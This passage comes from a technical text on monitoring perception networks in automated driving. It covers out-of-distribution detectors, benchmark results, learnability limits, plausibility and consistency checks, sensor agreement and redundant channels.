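$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is −8.0 for the first set of scores and −1.0 for the second. If familiar images usually have an energy near −8, an image at −1 is suspicious. The detector flags every image whose energy is above the operating threshold.

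Both scores fail when an unfamiliar image produces large raw scores. Doubling the first set to 16, 4 and 2 lowers the energy to −16, so the image seems even more familiar. ReAct reduces this problem by capping unusually large feature values before the network computes its raw scores. Another method, ASH, removes many of the small feature values and rescales the rest.

### Distances between features

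The Mahalanobis method, described earlier, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. A nearest-neighbour detector compares them with individual training images instead:

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - f_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $f(x)$ is the new image's list of features, and $f_{(k)}$ is the list for the $k$-th closest training image. With $k$ above 1, a single odd training image can't make all the inputs near it look familiar.

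Suppose the training images of pedestrians form two groups, with values near −3 and 3 for some feature. Their average is 0, so the Mahalanobis method treats a new image at 0 as a typical pedestrian, although no training image resembles it. The nearest-neighbour method instead measures the distance to the closest training image, which is about 3 here, but it has to store the features of the training images and search them for every frame.

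### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it only on familiar images and use the difference between the original and the rebuilt image as the suspicion score. It should rebuild unfamiliar images poorly, but a capable autoencoder may rebuild them well too.

Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have a related weakness, in that a better model of the training data is not necessarily a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar values flags anything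 far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A rule that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but choosing that direction requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie. In the paper's image tests, a modern image generator failed badly at detection.

### Training with example outliers

Developers can also collect images of things outside the network's classes and train it to assign every class equal probability on them. This method, outlier exposure, works best if the examples resemble what the network later encounters. A variant adds an extra "none of these" class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network this way to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice. In a separate test, outlier exposure reduced a network's accuracy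 on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

### Monitors of neuron activation ranges

An activation monitor records the values that the network's internal units produced in training and flags an image that produces values outside the recorded ranges. A 2020 method called Outside-the-Box works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the chosen feature values.
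2. For each class, store the lowest and highest value of every feature. Together these ranges form a box. A class whose images fall into several groups can have several boxes.
3. During use, flag an image if any of its features lies outside the boxes of the predicted class.

One monitor flags an input when a feature falls outside the range seen in training for the predicted class. If a feature ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 for training images of pedestrians, the monitor flags a new "pedestrian" with a value of 1.4. The check takes only a few comparisons, and engineers can see which feature caused the flag. But one unusual training image can widen a range, and the ranges also allow combinations of values that never occurred together in training. Another monitor stores patterns of active and inactive units and flags any pattern that did not occur in training.

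Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made a simple improvement to Outside-the-Box by building the boxes without the training images that the network misclassified, which were often atypical. Across 54 tests, the average share of errors that the monitor flagged rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct. The current version of the idea, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), examines which layers to monitor and how to group the training images into boxes.

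### Results on near and far unfamiliar inputs

*OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark, divides out-of-distribution (OOD) images into two groups. Near-OOD images differ from the training images only in class, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style or setting. For a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

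*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to about 40 methods. The table gives some of the AUROCs it reports for separating unfamiliar from familiar images with a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Maximum logit | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 |
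| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Several methods clearly beat the softmax baseline on far-OOD images, but hardly any did on near-OOD ones. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, however, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC to 0.88, while the best method without outliers reached 0.81. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the example outliers, which resembled one of the test sets. Several other methods beat outlier exposure on far-OOD images, which did not resemble the outliers.

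The newest benchmark has much harder near-OOD images because the original human labellers confused them with known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's test images for wrong labels and kept 655 whose actual subject belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

Rozumnyi and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. Researchers call this share the FPR@95, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share flagged. These are the results for the most accurate network they tested, each with the best of 21 detectors:

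| Unfamiliar images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Plants | 98.8% |
| Varied objects (OpenImage-O) | 94.2% |
| Hand-checked unknown classes (NINCO) | 83.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate the performance a team would get in practice, because the researchers picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results, while a team has to choose one before use. A network with more than 20 times as many parameters raised the last figure only to 35.6%. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) explains that near-OOD images are hard to detect because they activate the features of a known class in much the same way as real members of that class.

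Vision-language models did better when given a list of alternatives. These models compare an image with written names, so developers can add names of things outside the known classes. One such model flagged 28% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images without a list. It flagged 49% when given names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of the known classes. It flagged 94% when given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, so it could distinguish most of them, but only if their names were listed beforehand.

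Benchmarks can also contain mistakes that distort a detector's score. Some older sets of "unfamiliar" images include objects from known classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them loses points. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns of a different mistake, in which researchers label one of the trained classes as "unfamiliar" but leave its images in the data used to fit the detector. The result then reflects this leak and is poor evidence of the detector's quality. A team should ask a supplier which classes were unfamiliar and whether any of their images were in the fitting data.

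### How training changes the ranking

The best detector for one network can be worse than guessing on another. ASH led the ResNet-50 table, but *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.45 for ASH on Swin-T, which has a different architecture. Guessing would score 0.5, and the softmax baseline scored 0.82.

A detector's performance depends on how the network was trained, even if the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, and no detector was best for all of them. Detection was generally better on more accurate versions, but some training methods made detection slightly worse while raising accuracy further.

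Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern behind these changes. They varied the architecture, training method and training data, and used measured distances between image sets to sort the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups. For finding errors on familiar images, simple scores based on the softmax shares were best on both architectures. For unfamiliar images, the results depended on the network:

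- On convolutional networks, the older type of image network, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near images. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less familiar.
- On vision transformers, the type that has largely replaced them in research, the leading scores measured how badly a simplified version of the features matched the original.

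The rankings correlated (0.37 to 0.70) with how tightly the features of each class clustered around their average and how evenly the class averages were spread, a pattern known as neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this pattern to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network, without any unfamiliar images. Compared with always using the best single detector, using the best detector on the shortlist cut the gap to the ideal choice by 55% to 80%, but a team would still have to work out which detector on the shortlist is best. The main tests used small images and moved from one convolutional network to another, so the method needs testing on road images.

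If developers retrain the camera network, the team may therefore have to replace its OOD detector as well as measure it again.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An OOD detector may find every unfamiliar input and still miss most of the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues therefore distinguish OOD inputs from out-of-model-scope inputs, the ones a particular network gets wrong. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images moderately, their network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all the brightened images would correctly identify them as unusual, but 80% of its flags would reject a correct answer.

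A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can be simulated by using the known origin of each image. In most tests with unknown classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified familiar images. Ranking monitors by OOD detection also did not reliably identify the best one for finding errors.

The shortfall is much larger when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the camera network gets every unfamiliar frame and 1% of ordinary frames wrong. In a million frames, it makes about 10,000 errors on ordinary frames and 100 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch those 100, or about 1% of all errors. The team could give the detector full credit in the row for unfamiliar objects but not in the rows for errors on familiar ones.

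Li, Lu and colleagues also object that scores from a classifier often don't measure unfamiliarity, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

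Output scores detect unfamiliar inputs poorly because they measure uncertainty about which known label fits. A familiar photograph can look uncertain because it contains several objects, while an unfamiliar photograph can look certain. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds on common output scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this either, because it would fall to zero with unlimited training data even though unfamiliar objects would still exist.

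Li, Lu and colleagues tested how much a better score could help by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector never has both. The classifier still couldn't separate some of the images, and its error on a near-OOD dataset was more than 5% for the largest network they tested. The error falls slowly as networks get larger.

Researchers on camera-based aircraft landing distinguish inputs that are unfamiliar from inputs the network gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats out-of-model-scope monitoring as a separate task and judges monitors by how well they anticipate the network's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features the output normally relies on are present,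 and discarding the output if they aren't. Such a monitor could reject an image even if it looks like an ordinary runway approach and produces a confident output.

### Judging both kinds of failure together

One way to address the objection is to keep the OOD detector and add a separate check for errors on familiar inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues give each input an OOD score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an output only if both scores pass. An accepted output counts as a success only if the input is familiar and the answer is correct.

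Joint metrics can reverse a comparison based on unfamiliar inputs alone. A network trained with CutMix was better than a normally trained one at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images. The joint metrics favoured the normally trained network.

On the same test data, the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single threshold, because a team can always set the second so low that it rejects nothing. But a team has to fix both thresholds before use and may choose badly. Using two checks can also raise more false alarms. If each check flags 5% of correct outputs, the two together can flag up to 10%.

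In the benchmark tests, a dedicated OOD score clearly helped on far-OOD images but very little on near-OOD ones. Joint assessment therefore corrects how teams measure a monitor, but it doesn't make near-OOD objects much easier to detect.

### What a detector can learn without examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any training method that sees only familiar data could guarantee good OOD detection. To provide this guarantee, the method's error has to approach the lowest possible error as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that might occur.

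They proved that this is impossible if all combinations are allowed. The proof uses a condition that any learnable case must satisfy. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ be a decision rule's average error on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With $\inf$ standing for the lowest value that any available rule $h$ can reach, the condition is

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

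The condition requires one rule to perform as well on the mixture as two specialised rules would on the separate parts. Suppose a van and an unfamiliar machine look identical in fog. A rule that accepts such frames makes no errors on vans, and a rule that flags them makes none on machines, so the right side is zero. No single rule can do both, so the left side is above zero and the condition fails. Whether it is better to accept or flag these frames depends on how common the machines are, which can't be learned from the training data.

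Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because a finite set of training images doesn't determine where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues also found learnable cases, including images that clearly differ from the training data in both class and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. An extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for the AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not be enough to solve the problem.

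Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They strengthened one of the impossibility results but showed that detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width $\tau$ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

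These theorems concern guarantees, so a detector can still work well on particular data. But they show that a claimed detection rate for "unfamiliar objects" depends on an assumption about what those objects are like. A fallen tree probably differs enough from every pedestrian in the training data to be detected, but a person in a carnival costume may not differ enough from a statue.

### A million frames

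Suppose the team has a good OOD detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and flags 5% of normal ones. One frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, the numbers are:

| | Frames | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are correct, or about one in 527. At 30 frames a second, a million frames take a little over nine hours, so the detector raises about 1.5 false flags a second, far too many for a car to brake at each one.

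For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one normal frame in 10,000 while still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks that fix the false-alarm rate at 5% don't show whether any detector can do this. False alarms may also be a bigger problem on the road. Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points when blurred or restyled images of known classes counted as familiar.

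A detector with this many false alarms can still be useful if responding to them takes little effort. The car could save the most suspicious frames for engineers to examine, which may reveal a missing class or a gap in the ODD. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each alert and checking whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. But saving frames doesn't improve the monitoring rating for the current journey, because the car doesn't act on the alarm.

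Even with a suitable response, the team would struggle to justify the 95% figure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers can measure an OOD detector's false-alarm rate on normal data, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. They can compare detectors on chosen datasets, but the results don't show what share of unfamiliar inputs each detector would catch in use.

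A team can justify a coverage figure for a narrower check. If a network is designed for German roads, the car can use its location to detect that it has left Germany. In the paper's example, journeys outside Germany make up 50% of all uses outside the intended conditions, and the check detects 99% of those journeys. The check then covers at least 49.5% of all uses outside the intended conditions, provided the team has evidence for the 50%.

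## Plausibility and consistency checks on perception outputs

Engineers can check a perception network's output by comparing it with information from another source. Similarly, a car can check that it is still in Germany because its position comes from satellites rather than the camera network. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that check for contradictions during use, for example between sensors or between frames. Most of these checks do not use the network's confidence score, so they can catch wrong outputs that have a high score.

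The table gives an example of each kind. LiDAR is a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses.

| Check | Input | Rule (the monitor flags a violation) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Size, speed and position of each object | No pedestrian moves faster than 12 m/s | Wrong outputs with ordinary values |
| Continuity | The last few frames | A pedestrian in mid-image does not vanish in one frame | Objects the network never detected |
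| Map | The car's position and a stored map | A traffic light on the map appears in the output | Anything the map leaves out, such as pedestrians |
| Tasks of one network | Distance and class of each image region | Sky is far away, and road is flat | Errors that affect both outputs alike |
| Sensors | Objects from camera and LiDAR | Every LiDAR object overlaps a camera object | Objects that both miss |

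### Physics and geometry

If a pedestrian's detected position jumps 3 metres between two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, the implied speed is 90 metres per second, so the output must be wrong. Checks on size and speed would miss a pedestrian mislabelled as a statue, because both values are ordinary.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) uses more detailed physics to check a network that estimates which way a vehicle faces. A program calculates the radar reflections that a vehicle with the estimated position, size and heading should produce. It repeats this for headings up to 10° to either side and chooses the heading whose calculated reflections best match the actual ones. On 1,192 test frames of a single car indoors, the share of headings wrong by at least 5° fell from 23.7% to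 15.9%.

The program corrects headings instead of raising flags, so the study gives no detected fraction. Even when it started from correct headings, the program changed them by 3.35° on average, which is close to the network's average error of 3.5°. A monitor that flagged small disagreements would therefore often be flagging the program's error instead of the network's.

Known objects allow a stricter test. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on a runway so that an aircraft can calculate its position. All the points should fit a single aircraft position, so the monitor finds the best fit and flags the output if too much mismatch remains. The check separated normal outputs from artificial errors that misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. It would miss an error that moved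 all the points as if the aircraft were somewhere else, because little mismatch would remain.

Real errors can be harder to catch than artificial ones. In *I See You* (2026), robots work out where they stand relative to each other by aligning their laser scans. One check rejects a result that puts two robots in the same space. Another rejects a result if one robot doesn't appear where it should in the other's scan. Together they rejected 200 wrong results, about 37% of the total, and only a handful of correct ones. The second check caught about 70% of wrong results in open spaces but rarely rejected anything in cluttered ones. A wrong result could pass if a bush or another robot was in the expected place.

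### Agreement between outputs of one network

Some networks estimate the distance of each image region as well as its class. *A Threefold Review on Deep Semantic Segmentation* (2023) gives two rules that link these outputs: sky is always far away, and roads are always flat. If the network labels a region "road" but its distance estimates show an upright shape 1.7 metres tall, at least one output is wrong. Such a rule could reveal a pedestrian whom the network never detected. But both outputs come from the same image, so glare can corrupt both at once. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) finds manipulated images with a related check that compares edges in the image with edges in the two outputs.

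Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning, which a monitor can compare with the path they plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used language models to judge whether the two agree. It scored the judges by F1, which combines the fraction of inconsistencies detected with the fraction of flags that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1. Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 given only the path's coordinates and 0.82 given the path relative to the lanes. Without the lanes, judges often mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. These scores measure only the detection of inconsistency, and a model's reasoning can agree with its path even when the path is unsafe.

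### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) proposed a simple way to write and run such rules. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means no problem. The paper's sensor-agreement assertion projects LiDAR boxes onto the camera image to check that they match the camera's boxes. For rules about time, developers specify how to identify each object, which of its properties should stay the same and a minimum time $T$. The software then flags an object that changes its class, or one that disappears and returns within $T$ seconds.

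Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues ran six of them on street video, driving data, television news and heart recordings, and checked 50 random flags from each. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of the checked flags were real model errors. Some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a confidence threshold would have missed them.

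The 88% figure is for a rule that flags objects that appear too briefly. The other six flags came from mistakes in the code that matched objects between frames. Kang and colleagues didn't count the errors that no assertion flagged, so their results don't give the fraction of errors detected. They also couldn't use the time-based rules on the driving data, which had only two frames a second.

### Temporal logic

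Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, wrote their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. If $P_i(t)$ is the confidence for object $i$ in frame $t$, one rule is

$$P_i(t) > 0.8 \;\text{ and }\; i \text{ is away from the image edge} \;\Rightarrow\; P_i(t-1) > 0.7$$

One rule requires that an object the network detects confidently in mid-image was also there one frame earlier. The rule excludes objects near the image edges to prevent false alarms when objects enter or leave the picture normally. A second rule requires an object's boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%.

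One consistency rule flags an object that appears in mid-image but was missing from the previous frame. If the network loses a pedestrian, this rule raises a flag only when the network detects the pedestrian again, which may be too late. It also flags a child who runs out from behind a parked van, although the network made no mistake. To act in time, a monitor needs the reverse rule, which flags a confident detection in mid-image that is missing from the next frame.

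Checking either rule took about half a millisecond with ten objects in view. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only this run time, not the fraction of failures detected or the false-alarm rate.

A logical rule also depends on reliable facts. Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that turning camera images into logical statements takes extra learned components, which are often brittle. They instead apply temporal rules directly to a network's internal features. In tests on robot manipulation, their monitor's results closely matched what had happened, but a rule about internal features is harder to inspect than one about pedestrians.

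### Working out which part is wrong

When two outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combined many comparisons to find the faulty part. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, where it detected obstacles separately by camera, LiDAR and radar, then merged the results into a fourth output. Three tests compared the number, positions and classes of obstacles in each of the six pairs of outputs. If the camera disagrees with the radar and the LiDAR while those two agree, the camera is probably at fault. One version of their program searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain all 18 test results, and another estimates the most probable set.

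Most versions detected more than 80% of the cases with a fault, and more than 90% of their flags were correct. Raising a flag whenever any test failed gave the right result in 89% of cases, compared with 77% for the probabilistic version, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Identifying the faults was harder. The probabilistic version found 67% of them, and 85% of the faults it named were real. The test samples came from the same ten scenarios as the training samples, so performance may be worse in new situations.

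In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not. This disagreement raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and the LiDAR both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

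Antonante and colleagues also calculated that their program is guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous faults if a test always fails when any output it compares is wrong. The number drops to three if a test can pass when all the faults it covers are present, as happened with the deer, and to zero under a still weaker assumption. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) states that an earlier version of the method relies heavily on a correct model of the system.

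### The pedestrian who never appears

Suppose a pedestrian stands in view for 60 frames. If the network misses the person only in the 30th frame, the person vanishes from the output and then reappears, which breaks the continuity rule, and the monitor raises a flag. If the network misses the person in all 60 frames, its output is the same as for an empty road and breaks no continuity rule.

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, acknowledge this limit in their monitor for missed cars. Its continuity check follows each detected car through the video and flags places where the car should still be but the network no longer detects it. A second check compares the left and right images of a stereo camera. In both checks, a small learned classifier then removes likely false alarms. On the driving dataset KITTI, the continuity check with the best of three networks had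 an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But this score covers only the candidate errors that the check proposed, so a car that the network never detected doesn't count as a miss.

If $s$ is the share of missed pedestrians whom the network never detects, and the rule catches a fraction $q$ of the others, then

$$\text{detected fraction} = (1 - s)\,q \;\leq\; 1 - s$$

With $s = 40\%$ and $q = 95\%$, the rule detects 57% of the missed pedestrians, and improving the rule cannot raise that share above 60%.

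The result also depends on whether the team counts pedestrians or frames. Suppose the network loses 90 pedestrians for one frame each and never detects 10 others, who are in view for 60 frames each. A perfect continuity rule catches 90 of the 100 missed pedestrians (90%) but only 90 of the 690 frames with a miss (13%). It doesn't catch any of the 10 pedestrians the network never detects, who are in the most danger.

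Short misses are often harmless. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that a single wrong output doesn't lead directly to an accident in a well-designed system, and that persistent failures are the greater concern. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software keeps track of the vehicle until the network has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A rule that flags every one-frame gap could therefore have a high detected fraction without preventing many accidents.

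Continuity rules can still catch some dangerous errors. In Yang and Wang's simulation, the network detected the pedestrian before the car turned into the sun, so a rule could flag the lost detection in the first frame of glare. If the pedestrian had come into view during the glare, the rule would have had no earlier detection to compare with.

Checks on the input image don't need an earlier detection. Kaakai and Raffi tested simple rules for brightness and blur on photographs of welds, and an independent laboratory evaluated the rules on 11,000 images. They caught 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, but 21% to 32% of their flags were false. The laboratory counted degraded images, not wrong answers by the network, so a team would still have to measure how many of the network's misses these rules catch.

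The team should give "pedestrian lost after detection" and "pedestrian never detected" separate rows in the worksheet, because a continuity rule can improve the monitoring rating only for the first.

### What a second sensor can reveal

A sensor-agreement check can catch a camera network's persistent misses, because a LiDAR may detect a pedestrian that the camera network never detects. The check can't catch objects that both sensors miss. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often both miss by running a camera network and a LiDAR network separately on 187,544 labelled objects from the nuScenes driving dataset. Both networks detected 28.4% of the pedestrians, only the camera network detected 13.7%, only the LiDAR network detected 20.8%, and neither detected 37.1%.

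The camera network therefore missed 57.9% of the pedestrians. The LiDAR network detected 20.8 of those 57.9 percentage points, so even a perfect comparison would reveal only 36% of the camera's misses. The same calculation for all kinds of objects shows how the limit changes with distance:

| Distance | Missed by the camera network | Highest possible detected fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 72% |
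| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 24% |

These limits are rough because Cao and colleagues counted a badly placed box as a miss and used two networks from 2022 and 2023. Both shares of misses shrank when they tried stronger networks. But the table shows why a team has to measure how often both sensors miss the same object. That frequency depends on whether the sensors' errors have shared causes.

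An agreement check also needs accurately aligned sensors. If a knock shifts the camera, boxes around the same pedestrian may no longer overlap, and the monitor raises false alarms. The learned detector in *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) found 98% of such shifts without a false alarm. Cost is another obstacle, and *TRIM* (2026) notes that adding sensors purely for monitoring isn't always worthwhile in production vehicles.

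### Why the rules are easier to defend

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Plausibility rules suit safety cases well because an assessor can read a 60-line rule, test it at its limits and work out what it will do. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors. They add that a separate safety team can develop an external monitor without retraining the network. Kaakai and Raffi require that a monitor share no dangerous failure mode with the network it checks. A maximum plausible speed for pedestrians comes from physics, so a gap in the network's training data doesn't affect it.

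However, the rule's inputs are often more complex than the rule itself. A continuity rule needs software that follows each object between frames, and a sensor-agreement rule may need a second neural network to find objects in the LiDAR data. The safety case has to cover these parts too. An assessor who confirms that a rule works as intended also still doesn't know what share of the network's errors it catches.

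### When the unusual is real

Plausibility rules describe what normally happens, so some rare events break them. A person lying in the road fails a minimum-height rule, and a lorry carrying cars can look like several vehicles in the same place. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods with built-in knowledge of the application seem to produce more false positives and need expert design for each new application.

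A monitor that deletes objects it flags as "impossible" can turn a correct detection of a person in the road into a silent failure. It is safer to keep the object and make the car more cautious, but false flags will then make the car cautious unnecessarily. If real events break a rule once in 10,000 frames, a car that processes 30 frames a second gets a false flag about every five and a half minutes.

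*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid braking every time a monitor reports a failure. The method constructs another plausible version of the scene, for example with a pedestrian where the network reported none, and compares how risky the car's planned path is in the two versions. The car can carry on if the possible pedestrian is far from the path, but it triggers a safety manoeuvre if the path leads towards them. The method runs only after a monitor reports a failure, so it can't help when every check has missed a pedestrian.

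## Redundant networks and sensors

A second network or sensor can detect a pedestrian the first one missed, even if the miss breaks no plausibility rule. Engineers run the two as separate channels and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so the comparison can flag an error even when the correct answer is unknown. If both channels make the same error, their outputs agree and the failure stays silent.

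| Arrangement | Response to disagreement | When a failure stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels compared | Stop, slow down or use a backup | Both make the same error |
| Vote among three channels | Use the majority's output | Two make the same error |
| Complex network with a simple checker | The checker overrides or restricts the network | The checker misses the error too |
| Separate sensor types | Any of the above | Every sensor channel misses the object |

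Conventional software has compared the outputs of paired programs for decades. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a short delay if their outputs differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways switched signals to red when two programs gave different results.

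A pair of channels that stops on disagreement is safe if one channel is correct, while a majority vote among three needs two correct channels. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, the pair is safe in 99% of cases and the three-channel vote in 97%. But the vote can keep the system running after a disagreement.

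### How dependence limits detection

Suppose each of two networks misses a fraction $p$ of objects. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both networks always miss the same objects. By the definition of correlation,

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The $p^2$ is the chance of a joint miss under independence, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a quantity that equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Rearranging gives

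$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If each network misses 1% of objects and $r = 0$, both miss 0.01%. If $r = 0.3$, both miss 0.31%, or 31 times as many. The second network then catches about 69% of the first one's misses, not 99%. In general,

$$\text{detected fraction} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both miss})}{p} = (1-p)(1-r)$$

For accurate networks, the detected fraction is therefore close to $1 - r$. If developers halve both networks' error rates and the correlation stays the same, about half as many silent failures remain, but the detected fraction hardly changes.

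The comparison also flags objects that only the second network misses. In the example with $r = 0.3$, it flags 1.4% of objects, and the first network is correct on half of them.

### Why separate designs fail together

Two networks that share no code or training images can still have correlated errors, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose glare affects 1% of frames. Each network misses the pedestrian in 50% of those frames and in 0.5% of the others, and within each group the misses are independent. Each network then misses the pedestrian in about 1% of all frames, and both miss in about 0.25%, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.25. The second network catches about 75% of the first one's misses across all frames but only 50% in glare, so the team should use 50% in the low-sun row.

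Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

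The programs were reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would lead us to expect only about 126 such cases if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistakes. For instance, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases.

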